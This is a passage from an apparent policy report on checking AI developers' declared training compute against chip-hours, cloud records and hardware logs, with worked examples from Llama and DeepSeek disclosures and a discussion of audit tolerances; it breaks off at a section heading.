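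Developers also can't be expected to keep every checkpoint. If Meta had saved one every four minutes for 54 days, the roughly 19,000 checkpoints would have taken up more than 90,000 terabytes. A more practical method is to keep full copies at longer intervals and a hash of every checkpoint, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could then check the lineage and have the developer re-run a stretch of training between two full copies. The developer would need to lodge the hashes with someone else during training, since otherwise it could later create a new set for an invented history.

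## Published disclosures as test cases

Some developers publish a model's parameter count (P), training tokens (D) and chip-hours, which is enough for a rough comparison even though outsiders rarely see job logs or checkpoints. Dividing 6PD by the most operations the chips could perform in those chip-hours gives their average utilisation, assuming they did only the declared training. A value in the usual range suggests that the published numbers are consistent, while one far outside it suggests that a number is wrong or that the hours and tokens describe different work.

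The chip-hours below all come from developers rather than independent meters, so these tests cannot show whether the underlying records are genuine.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published every input for its largest Llama 3.1 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In its documentation for the Llama 3.1 models, Meta lists 30.84 million H100 hours for this one. The calculation is

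6PD = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

N × L × H = (30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) = 1.098 × 10^26 FLOP

implied utilisation = (3.79 × 10^25) ÷ (1.098 × 10^26) = 34.5 per cent

Meta's own compute figure equals 6PD to two digits, so it almost certainly comes from the same formula and is not a separate measurement.

Meta reported an MFU of 43 per cent on 8,192 chips and 41 per cent on 16,384 chips, falling to 38 per cent on the larger number with very long training texts. All three are higher than 34.5 per cent. At 41 per cent, the reported hours would amount to 4.50 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 19 per cent more than 6PD.

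Attention explains part of the gap. Erben and colleagues cite a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is easy to reproduce. With a model width of 16,384, the attention computation left out of 6PD is n ÷ 12d of the 6PD total, or 4.2 per cent for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent for texts of 131,072 tokens. If 5 per cent of the training used the longer texts, the average is 7.3 per cent and the total is 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The true number may be a little lower, because Meta prevented tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same input. Meta took its definition of MFU from Google researchers, who included attention, so 4.06 × 10^25 is probably the better figure to compare with the hours. Using it raises the implied utilisation to 37 per cent.

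Lost time could explain the rest. Meta's interruption record suggests that failures and restarts took between 2 and 10 per cent of the run.

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All reported hours at 41 per cent MFU | 4.50 × 10^25 |
| The same, less 2 to 10 per cent for lost time | 4.05 to 4.41 × 10^25 |
| 6PD | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| 6PD plus attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Residual | 0 to 3.5 × 10^24 |

The residual is at most about 9 per cent of the declared compute, a good result for public data. To narrow it further, an auditor would need to know what the chip-hours cover. Meta describes them only as the total time required for training each model, so they may or may not include idle chips, fine-tuning and discarded work. They equal 78 days on 16,384 chips, whereas Meta's interruption record covers 54 days.

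The same numbers also show how much under-reporting a check of implied utilisation can miss. If Meta had really trained on 18.7 trillion tokens, 20 per cent more than it reported, the implied utilisation would have been 41 per cent. That is closer to the reported MFU than the figure implied by the reported token count. If Meta had declared only half its real compute, the discrepancy would be easier to catch, because the training would have needed a utilisation of 69 per cent, well above the reported MFU.

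### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2.664 million H800 chip-hours. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak rate for the arithmetic used in training.

6PD = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

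N × L × H = (2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) = 9.48 × 10^24 FLOP

The implied utilisation is 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, almost the same as for Llama 3.1 405B. The hours also fit the cluster size that Erben and colleagues give, since 2,048 chips would accumulate 2.664 million hours in 54 days.

However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8. Utilisation is only 17 per cent when measured against the FP8 peak, and would be 26 per cent if half of the operations were in each format. All three percentages describe the same run at the same speed. The choice of peak matters when an auditor estimates operations from chip-hours. An auditor who assumed 35 per cent of the FP8 peak would calculate 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP and suspect DeepSeek of declaring only half its compute.

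Comparing chip-hours per operation avoids having to choose a peak speed for the chips. DeepSeek, for V3, and Meta, for Llama 3.1 405B, both used 0.81 million chip-hours per 10^24 FLOP, calculated as 6PD. If both sets of figures are right, DeepSeek got no more useful work per chip-hour from 8-bit arithmetic than Meta got from 16-bit. DeepSeek's slower connections between chips and V3's more complicated design may have offset the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic. An auditor with records from several large runs could use this ratio to look for unusual declarations without assuming a utilisation rate.

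### Smaller models from the same company

The agreement gets worse for smaller models. Meta lists 7.0 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.46 million for Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which documents two smaller models released in September 2024, lists 460,000 hours for the model with 3.21 billion parameters and 370,000 for the one with 1.23 billion. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens and the Llama 3.2 models on "up to" 9 trillion, so the last two utilisation figures in the table are upper limits.

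| Model | Tokens (trillions) | 6PD (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Implied utilisation (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.664 million | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | up to 9 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 460,000 | 11% |
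| Llama 3.2 1B | up to 9 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 370,000 | 5% |

Attention accounts for some of the decline, because it makes up a larger share of the operations in a narrow model. If Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on the same mixture of short and long texts, including attention in the operation count raises the implied utilisation to 37 per cent for the largest model, 29 per cent for the 70B model and 17 per cent for the 8B model. Utilisation for the largest model is still about twice that for the smallest.

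It is unclear why small models do so badly. Epoch AI's 2022 guide expected the opposite, since a small model can fit in the memory of a single chip and needs less communication. Meta's engineers may have put less effort into tuning the smaller runs because they cost far less. Or the hours may include work that 6PD leaves out, such as fine-tuning, repeated attempts and tests, which would make up more of a small project.

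In either case, an auditor who applied the 405B model's utilisation to the 8B model's hours would get 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.5 times the figure from 6PD, even though the two models have the same developer, chip type and general design, and were trained on much the same data. This discrepancy supports limiting comparisons to models of similar size, and even then an auditor should check what the hours include.

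### The Commission's Model H

The European Commission ran into this problem in the annex to its guidelines, where it estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, partly to justify the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. The highest estimate, 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, is for "Model H", the model with 370,000 H100 hours discussed earlier.

Meta gives the same hours, chip and approximate size for Llama 3.2 1B. The match is an inference that the Commission has not confirmed, but it is very unlikely that another model's documentation has the same three details.

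If the match is right, the missing token count is at most 9 trillion, not the 36 trillion assumed earlier, and the calculation becomes

6PD = 6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

N × L × H = 370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) = 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation, but the declared training accounts for only 5 per cent. The Commission's estimate is about ten times the architecture-based one, and the two fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 threshold.

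#### Could distillation explain the difference?

Meta trained the model partly by distillation, teaching it to match the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Logits are the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Running a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes far more computation per token than training a student with 1.23 billion, so the teachers' computation could easily account for a tenfold difference if the 370,000 hours included it.

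The training hours Meta reports for the 1B and 3B models probably don't include the time spent generating logits. Meta lists that time in a separate column, with a total of 86,000 hours and no breakdown by model. Its overall total of 916,000 hours is the sum of this figure and the two models' training hours.

The separate figure also limits how much the teachers could have done. At the 16-bit peak, 86,000 hours amount to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Running both teachers on all 9 trillion tokens would have taken

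2 × (78 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

which is more than four times as much. Either the teachers processed only part of the text, or some of their work appears elsewhere in Meta's table.

#### Could low utilisation explain it?

Utilisation of 5 per cent is possible and fits the downward trend from Meta's larger models, but a company with Meta's experience would normally notice utilisation that low. The hours would match an ordinary utilisation of 35 per cent only if the chips had trained an average of 8.5 billion parameters on every token, about seven times as many as the finished model has.

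Comparing the 1B and 3B models gives a hint about what happened. The 3B model has 1.98 billion more parameters and took 90,000 more hours. Training the extra parameters on 9 trillion tokens needs about 1.07 × 10^23 FLOP, and doing that in 90,000 hours implies a utilisation of 33 per cent, which is normal. At that rate, ordinary training would have taken about 56,000 hours for the 1B model and 146,000 for the 3B model. That leaves about 314,000 hours for each model.

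This pattern suggests that a large amount of chip time did not depend on the student's size. Handling the teachers' outputs could explain this, because the number of possible next tokens is the same for every student. So could a fixed programme of experiments or fine-tuning, or long waits for data. Two models are too few to distinguish these explanations, and the pattern may be a coincidence. Still, unlisted work or waiting time common to both models seems more likely than training software that was uniformly slow.

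#### Which side of the threshold?

The architecture-based estimate puts Llama 3.2 1B below 10^23 FLOP, but 6PD covers only the student, so the model's total could still be higher if the teacher's compute counts. For a model of this size, the guidelines count only compute that directly updates the parameters, and they don't specify whether a teacher's forward passes qualify. Erben and colleagues would count them, and they list distillation from a teacher's probabilities as an example of computation that belongs in the total.

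The 1B student model is 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP short of the threshold. The chips generating logits would have performed that much computation if they averaged only 11 per cent of their peak over the 86,000 hours. If the student used all of those logits, counting the teachers' work would therefore probably put it above the threshold again, although for a different reason from the Commission's.

Meta also used pruning, which means removing parameters from a larger model and then training what is left. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the larger model's training would count only towards the cumulative amount. The totals below assume 40 per cent utilisation for the teachers and Llama 3.1 8B as the model Meta pruned.

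| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| Training the student and running the teachers | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| The above and training the larger model that Meta pruned | 9.1 × 10^23 |
| The Commission's estimate for Model H | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The Commission's number lies inside this range, but only by accident, since its calculation did not include the teachers or the larger model.

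The mistake makes little difference to the threshold. The median of the Commission's eight estimates is 1.55 × 10^23 FLOP, and replacing the figure for Model H with 6.6 × 10^22 lowers the median only to 1.4 × 10^23. The mistake could matter more to small developers who use the example as a template. A company that assumed 50 per cent utilisation could wrongly conclude that its model was above 10^23 FLOP and take on duties that do not apply to it.

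"Model B", an image generator, has a milder version of the same problem. The European Commission started from 200,000 hours on A100 chips and again assumed 50 per cent utilisation, which gave about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The model would fall under the threshold if utilisation were below 46 per cent. Epoch AI suggested assuming 40 per cent for models other than large language models, which gives 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

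### The comparison of 23 models

Individual cases can mislead, so larger samples are useful. The main one is the comparison by Erben and colleagues mentioned earlier, which covers 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The two sets of compute figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression between them had an R² of 0.897, so a fitted line explained about 90 per cent of the variation.

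The ratios vary widely. If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, none can be below 1, so a standard deviation of 0.68 around a mean of 1.4 implies that a few models had much larger ratios than the rest. For example, 22 models with a ratio of 1.26 and one with a ratio of 4.5 would produce almost the same mean and standard deviation. An auditor would want to know why the estimates for that one model differed so much, which can't be determined from the mean and standard deviation.

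The two methods can differ substantially despite an R² of 0.897. R² measures errors relative to the variation among the models, and training compute can vary by many orders of magnitude. At this R², the typical distance from the fitted line is about a third of the standard deviation of the estimates. If the regression used logarithms and that standard deviation was a factor of ten, the typical error would be a factor of about two. R² can also be high when one method always gives twice the result of the other, because the fitted line absorbs a constant factor.

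The common claim that the methods agree within a factor of two comes from an older comparison that Epoch AI made for its 2022 guide. Epoch AI applied both methods to "a few models" and found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. In a note, it concluded more cautiously that they "tend to be" within a factor of two of each other. Erben and colleagues cite the guide for a maximum difference of a factor of two, but it reported only a tendency in a small sample. The standard deviation of 0.68 that Erben and colleagues found makes such a maximum doubtful.

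The models in this section provide a small additional test. Epoch AI suggested assuming 30 per cent utilisation for large language models when the real value is unknown. Applying that figure to the published hours, with the 16-bit peak throughout, gives estimates within about 20 per cent of 6PD for Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3. For the others, the hardware-based estimate is too high by a factor of 2.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, at least 2.8 for Llama 3.2 3B and at least 6 for Llama 3.2 1B. Five of the six models come from Meta, so the sample is weak evidence about the industry. The results do suggest that agreement is better for the large runs that thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP are meant to catch.

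Averaging the two estimates, as Erben and colleagues propose, does not solve the problem for small models. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, which is 18 per cent above the lower estimate when the higher one is 1.4 times as large, compared with 17 per cent for the harmonic mean mentioned earlier. But for Llama 3.2 1B, the geometric mean of 6.6 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 is 2.1 × 10^23, which doesn't match any sensible definition of the model's training compute, so the difference between the estimates needs to be explained before they are averaged.

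### Why published models are a biased sample

These comparisons include only models whose developers published the inputs for both methods. Such developers are more likely to keep careful records and to have results they are happy to show. A company that had concealed half of a training run would not knowingly publish the chip-hours that would expose it. The 23 models therefore show how far the two methods tend to diverge when developers cooperate, but not how often a check would catch an uncooperative developer.

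The numbers are also not fully independent of each other. When a developer derives its MFU from 6PD, the agreement is partly circular, as discussed earlier. Meta's published emissions don't provide a separate check on chip-hours either, because Meta evidently calculated them by multiplying the hours by a constant. They come to about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide per thousand chip-hours for all five Llama models above, so any error in the hours would also appear in the emissions.

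Published disclosures can still reveal differences in what their figures cover. For the Llama 3.2 models, Meta reports total emissions of 240 tonnes, which equals the sum for training the two models. At the same emissions per chip-hour, the 86,000 chip-hours the teacher models spent generating logits would add about 25 tonnes. The total of 916,000 chip-hours includes this work, but the emissions total on the same page appears to leave it out. An auditor who estimated chip-hours from the emissions total would therefore get about 830,000.

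Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. "370k" could mean anything from 365,000 to 375,000 hours, a range of less than 3 per cent. "Up to 9T tokens" is much vaguer because it sets no lower limit. If Meta trained the 1B model on 6 trillion tokens rather than 9 trillion, the 6PD estimate for that model would fall by a third.

### What closed developers publish

Most developers of the largest models do not publish enough information for any of these tests. Erben and colleagues write that it is unusual for developers to report training compute, and that those who do often don't explain how they estimated it. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table with entries up to February 2025, includes outsiders' estimates of what developers leave out. Its first 16 entries all have compute estimates above 10^25 FLOP, but only two, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, list both a parameter count and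 a token count that the developer disclosed.

For six of the 16, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the estimate comes from benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects models with known training compute, fits a curve for each benchmark that relates compute to score, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model in question. This estimates how much compute a typical developer would have needed, so it will be too high if the company trained its model unusually efficiently. It is no substitute for a declared figure, because a mismatch with chip records could reflect the developer's efficiency rather than dishonesty.

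The central estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The interval extends below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so outsiders using that estimate could not be sure that the model was above the threshold. Even estimates with the highest confidence label in Epoch AI's database, "confident", can be off by a factor of three in either direction, so a "confident" estimate of 10^25 FLOP covers a range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25.

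Nemotron-4 340B has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, so 6PD gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia reported using up to 6,144 H100s at an MFU of 41 to 42 per cent. According to *Compute-intensive models*, the technical report omits the one remaining figure needed for a hardware-based estimate, which must be the training time. If all 6,144 chips worked throughout, the run should have taken about 84 days. Anyone could have tested this if Nvidia had published the start and end dates.

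xAI disclosed less about Grok-3. The table estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the time that a cluster of 100,000 H100s was available and on the company's comparisons with its earlier models. At 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak, such a run would take about 136 days. Erben and colleagues report that xAI's cluster reached 100,000 chips in July 2024, and the company released Grok-3 seven months later, so there was enough time. But there would also have been enough time for a run with a third less compute, or a third more.

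Regulators are better placed than the public to check declared compute, because the Model Documentation Form also covers closed developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Commission can use fines to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers from 2 August 2026. The AI Office could therefore apply the calculation used for Llama 3.1 405B to models whose developers publish nothing. For distilled models, it would also need the teacher models' hours and token counts, which Meta's public documentation gives only in part.

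## Procedures for comparing a declaration with chip records

An authority that obtains chip-hours as well as a declared figure can ask whether the declared compute for a particular model is right. It can also ask whether the developer's chips had enough unexplained time to train another large model that nobody declared.

Erben and colleagues treat reporting too little compute for a model and failing to report the model at all as separate kinds of non-compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a similar division for treaties between states. It also separates unexplained use of known data centres from use of hidden ones, which would have no chip records to check.

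An auditor needs records of the jobs behind one model to check its declared compute, but needs much more complete records, covering every chip the developer could have used, to rule out an undeclared run. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s for a year, or 876 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, takes about 7 million chip-hours. The company could therefore account for 99 per cent of its chip-hours and still have trained an undeclared model above the threshold in the rest.

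### Asking the developer for two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate, so that the authority can check whether they agree. Ideally, developers would also give a formula for each phase of training and link its inputs to supporting documents.

If the estimates differ implausibly, for example by a factor of more than ten, or contradict other information from the developer, Erben and colleagues would treat this as evidence of non-compliance. The authority could then ask for a fuller justification, or make a third estimate from the energy used in training. They consider the procedure highly feasible because the AI Act already lets the Commission request the necessary documents.

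The hypothetical developer from earlier sections would pass easily. It declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and meters recorded 8.0 million reserved H100 hours. Suppose its MFU was 40 per cent while training was running. Applying that to all the hours gives 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, only 27 per cent more than the declared figure. However, the two estimates are on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold, and their harmonic mean, which Erben and colleagues suggest as the final figure, is slightly above it. The developer could be counted as over the threshold because of idle time and restarts, which take up chip-hours but don't add to the model's training compute.

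A factor of ten is also too loose to catch most false declarations. If the run had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer could report its chip-hours honestly, declare 9 × 10^24 and still pass. Smaller differences are harder to interpret because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two or so. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect fraud, since the developer supplies both estimates and can falsify them consistently. The check also starts from a declared model, so it can't find models the developer hasn't declared.

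### Using cloud companies' records

Cloud companies could supply records that the developer does not control. Erben and colleagues suggest that these companies report what kind of work a customer did and how much. A customer that rented tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a long time probably carried out a large training run. The cloud company could estimate the compute from the hardware and an assumed utilisation, or infer it from the data traffic between chips. Either method gives only an upper limit on the training run's compute, because the customer may have used the chips for other work.

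Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out an audit of this kind, which they think could be in place within about a year. They designed it for American export controls, in case the United States limits how much compute foreign cloud companies may supply to certain customers. As of July 2026, the export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. The audit has four steps:

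1. The cloud company collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, along with measurements of utilisation or power if it has them.
2. It makes a hardware-based estimate of the customer's compute from the chips' active time. If it has not measured utilisation, it assumes a default value or estimates the compute from power consumption.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
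4. Twice a year, it reports the totals to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls.

The comparison with billed hours could reveal missing jobs, but not an incorrect utilisation figure. In the hypothetical example, a default utilisation of 30 per cent gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a default of 40 per cent gives 1.14 × 10^25, so the choice of default determines whether the customer appears to have crossed the threshold. These totals also cover everything the customer ran, so an auditor would need to find out which jobs belonged to a particular model before checking its declaration.

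A customer could stay below a limit by spreading its work over several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a system for sharing information between providers, like those banks use against fraud. The records are less useful when the developer owns the data centre, because they no longer come from an independent party.

A European authority would also face the problem that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. This could help an honest developer whose figure was in doubt, but a dishonest one could decline to ask, or could ask only some of its cloud companies.

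### Accounting for every chip-hour

To rule out undeclared runs, an inspector can use compute accounting, which means subtracting every verified use from the chips' total capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work under a treaty that limits large training runs. Inspectors would first locate the chips and exclude facilities that could not support such a run. The remaining data centres would keep a register of what their chips did, which inspectors would check. Each data centre would then have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation.

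For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in 60 days. If inspectors verify 12 million, 2.4 million remain. Even at the peak 16-bit rate, the chips could perform only 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so a hidden 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP is impossible. An 8-bit run of that size would need 59 per cent utilisation, which is high but harder to rule out. To exclude a hidden run, inspectors should use the highest utilisation that is technically possible, because a hidden run could exceed the typical value.

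Checking the register is the difficult step. Inspectors could re-run some of the declared work, or try to identify it from measurements such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could then verify, without seeing any code, that those chips were not part of a large training run.

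Showing that chips only generated text would help an inspector rule out hidden training runs, but it would do less to establish whether a declared figure is right. The text could be private training data, and the European guidelines count the compute used to generate such data toward a model's cumulative compute. An auditor checking the declaration would therefore have to find out how the text was used.

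Scher and Thiergart call the final argument about remaining hours "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying work, and they consider this kind of verification difficult overall. It requires inspectors to know where all the relevant chips are. Even small facilities may matter, because a developer could link several sites of about 5,000 chips each for one large run.

A data centre's own statement of its total capacity may also be wrong or incomplete. "Verifying International Agreements on AI" proposes estimating total use independently with sensors such as power meters. A trusted cluster of separate, physically secured chips would check a sample of the declared work, and the declared uses would have to add up to the sensors' estimate. Operators could add the sensors to existing data centres, but the method also requires the trusted cluster.

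One unsolved problem is predicting the best utilisation a job could achieve on a particular cluster and how much power it would draw. Inspectors need this prediction because a developer could hide other work by claiming that its declared jobs ran more slowly and took more hours than they did. Even accurate predictions would not reveal work done in a data centre without sensors.

### Attaching the operation count to the results

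The methods described so far start with chip-hours and then have to establish which model they belong to. FlexHEG processors, the proposed monitors beside each AI chip, would record that connection during the work by attaching signed receipts to the data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a procedure for keeping the count:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. Its processor starts a new session with the count at zero.
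2. The processor counts the operations of its own chip. When that chip sends data to another, the processor attaches a log of the operations on every chip that could have influenced the data.
3. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping only the higher figure for each source so that it doesn't count the same operations twice.
4. When a result such as a finished model leaves the cluster, the processor can sign a certificate containing the log.

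An auditor need not see the full logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that the processors could combine them into a simpler claim, for example that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The logs could also help to rule out undeclared runs if a developer showed that the logs for all its work, together with verified idle time, added up to the full capacity of its data centres.

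The procedure assumes that the processors count accurately, that nobody can tamper with them, and that every relevant chip has one. It also has to handle data from outside the system, because a developer could save the results of one run and bring them back later as ordinary "training data", without their operation count. "Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees" suggests that auditors inspect samples of incoming data, or that the system accept only data that have existed for some time. If each run could use at most 10^26 FLOP and its results had to wait three months before reuse, building up to 10^27 FLOP in ten stages would take at least 30 months. This delay would discourage evasion, but the count would still leave out the operations from earlier stages.

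The logs may also miss operations on data that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning. Compute used for these discarded samples can count under the European guidelines, so a certificate could be too low. Recomputation could instead make it too high, so even this system would need some reconciliation.

### Reconciling the hypothetical run

An auditor can do a reconciliation with ordinary records. For the hypothetical developer, the first step is to calculate how long the declared training should have taken with 16-bit numbers at the reported MFU of 40 per cent:

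(9 × 10^24) ÷ (0.40 × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600) = 6.32 million chip-hours

The auditor then subtracts this and the other documented uses from the metered total.

| Item | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Metered time | 8.00 | 100% |
| Declared training at 40% MFU | 6.32 | 79.0% |
| Restarts and repeated training | 0.45 | 5.6% |
| Evaluation | 0.28 | 3.5% |
| Idle time | 0.15 | 1.9% |
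| Residual | 0.80 | 10.0% |

Working in chip-hours has the advantage that the auditor doesn't need to know how many operations the chips performed during restarts or tests. Only the residual has to be converted into operations. If it was additional training of the same model at the same MFU, it contained

(0.80 × 10^6) × 3,600 × 0.40 × (989 × 10^12) = 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute would then be 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. But the missing hours could have other explanations. If the chips were idle and nobody logged it, the declared figure is correct. If they generated private training data at 10 per cent utilisation, they performed 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

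The auditor can conclude more from the residual about undeclared models. Even at their peak rate, the chips could perform only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 0.80 million chip-hours with 16-bit numbers, or 5.7 × 10^24 with 8-bit numbers. That is too little to train a separate model above 10^25 FLOP but enough to train a smaller one, since training 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes only 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The auditor would also have to add any unexplained hours on the developer's other clusters, because nine residuals of this size would be enough for a run above 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

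#### If the MFU was different

The result depends heavily on the MFU. In the table, the hours for restarts, evaluation and idling stay the same, and the residual is again assumed to have been training at the stated MFU.

| MFU | Declared training (million chip-hours) | Residual (million chip-hours) | Possible extra training (FLOP) | Possible total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 7.02 | 0.10 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^24 |
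| 40% | 6.32 | 0.80 | 1.14 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| 44% | 5.75 | 1.37 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 |

A higher MFU means that the declared training took fewer chip-hours, which leaves more of them unexplained, and that each unexplained chip-hour could have held more training. Raising the MFU from 36 to 44 per cent therefore makes the number of unexplained chip-hours about 14 times as large and the possible extra training about 17 times as large. A developer that wanted to hide training would have a reason to report a low MFU.

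The possible total can also be calculated directly. Restarts, evaluation and idling account for 0.88 million chip-hours, so at most 7.12 million went into training:

possible total = (7.12 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × MFU = 2.535 × 10^25 × MFU

The compute estimated from the chip records reaches 10^25 FLOP at an MFU of 39.4 per cent. At 35.5 per cent, it equals the declared compute, leaving no residual. At a lower MFU, the chips could not have completed the declared training in the time recorded, so at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

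Measuring utilisation this precisely is difficult. In controlled tests, Pedersen and colleagues found that chip counters were off by up to two percentage points. With an error of that size, the true MFU could be anywhere between 38 and 42 per cent, and the total between 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold.

Looking for better explanations may be easier. At 40 per cent MFU, evidence that another 100,000 chip-hours did not go into training would bring the possible total below 10^25. A cluster of 10,000 chips runs up that many chip-hours in only ten hours.

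### The developer's part in the explanation

One objection to this procedure is that the developer supplies most of the explanations. It reports the MFU and keeps the logs of restarts, tests and idle time. A developer that wanted to conceal extra training could record it as restarts, tests or idle time, and the auditor would receive a complete but inaccurate account of how the chips were used.

However, each explanation implies other facts that the auditor can check. Suppose the job logs show the 50,200 repeated training steps from the earlier example. At 40 per cent MFU, repeating them took about 0.32 million chip-hours, which leaves 0.13 million of the chip-hours claimed for restarts. If the cluster failed as often per chip-hour as Meta's did when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, it would have failed about 157 times. The remaining chip-hours would then equal about five minutes of the whole cluster's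 time per failure, which is plausible for detecting a fault and reloading a checkpoint. The auditor could pick several of these failures and ask for the error messages and repair records.

The claim for evaluation is less convincing. The 500 tests in the earlier example took only 10^22 FLOP. At 10 per cent utilisation, that is about 28,000 chip-hours, or a tenth of what the developer claimed. The developer may have run many more tests, or the tests may have used the chips very inefficiently, but it should have logs that show this. If the logs accounted for only 28,000 chip-hours, the auditor would move the other 252,000 to the residual. The possible total would then rise to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

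Checking a sample is often enough to find widespread false entries. If a tenth of the chip-hours claimed for evaluation were really training, checking 30 of them at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, provided that each check could tell training from evaluation. The auditor should sample by chip-hour instead of by job, because one long job can contain more hidden training than hundreds of short ones.

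A well-forged log could still pass, unless the auditor re-runs some of the work or compares the log with records from outside the company. Sampling also doesn't help with the 0.80 million chip-hours in the residual, since the developer hasn't explained them. The auditor has to ask for an explanation or decide that the amount is small enough to accept.

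## How large a difference to tolerate

The 0.80 million chip-hours left over in that reconciliation could have supplied 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP of training, about 13 per cent of the declared compute. Whether an auditor should accept a residual that large depends on the tolerance, which is the largest difference or residual that passes without further inquiry. Four published figures could be starting points, but each has a different purpose.

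| Figure | Proposed by | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | European Commission | Error in a developer's own estimate, as a share of the reported number |
| 5% | Frontier Model Forum | Combined effect of approximations in the calculation |
| 20% | Erben and colleagues | Combined compute of techniques that a developer need not track in detail |
| Factor of 10 | Erben and colleagues | Gap between a developer's two estimates, beyond which the gap is evidence of non-compliance |

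None of them is a limit on the residual. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent because precise estimates are hard to obtain, especially before training ends, and it expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Forum is referring to small operations that can be left out of a formula, such as normalising the numbers that pass between layers or choosing which experts process a token.

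An authority that adopted the three percentages together would be very lenient. A developer could leave out techniques worth 20 per cent of its compute, omit another 5 per cent of the remainder through approximations, and use 30 per cent more compute than it estimated for the rest. A developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP could then have used 1.54 × 10^25.

Whether a tolerance applies before or after reconciliation also matters. In the hypothetical example, the raw difference at the reported MFU was 27 per cent, so a 30 per cent tolerance at that stage would end the inquiry before anyone checked the logs.

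### Where the 20 per cent comes from

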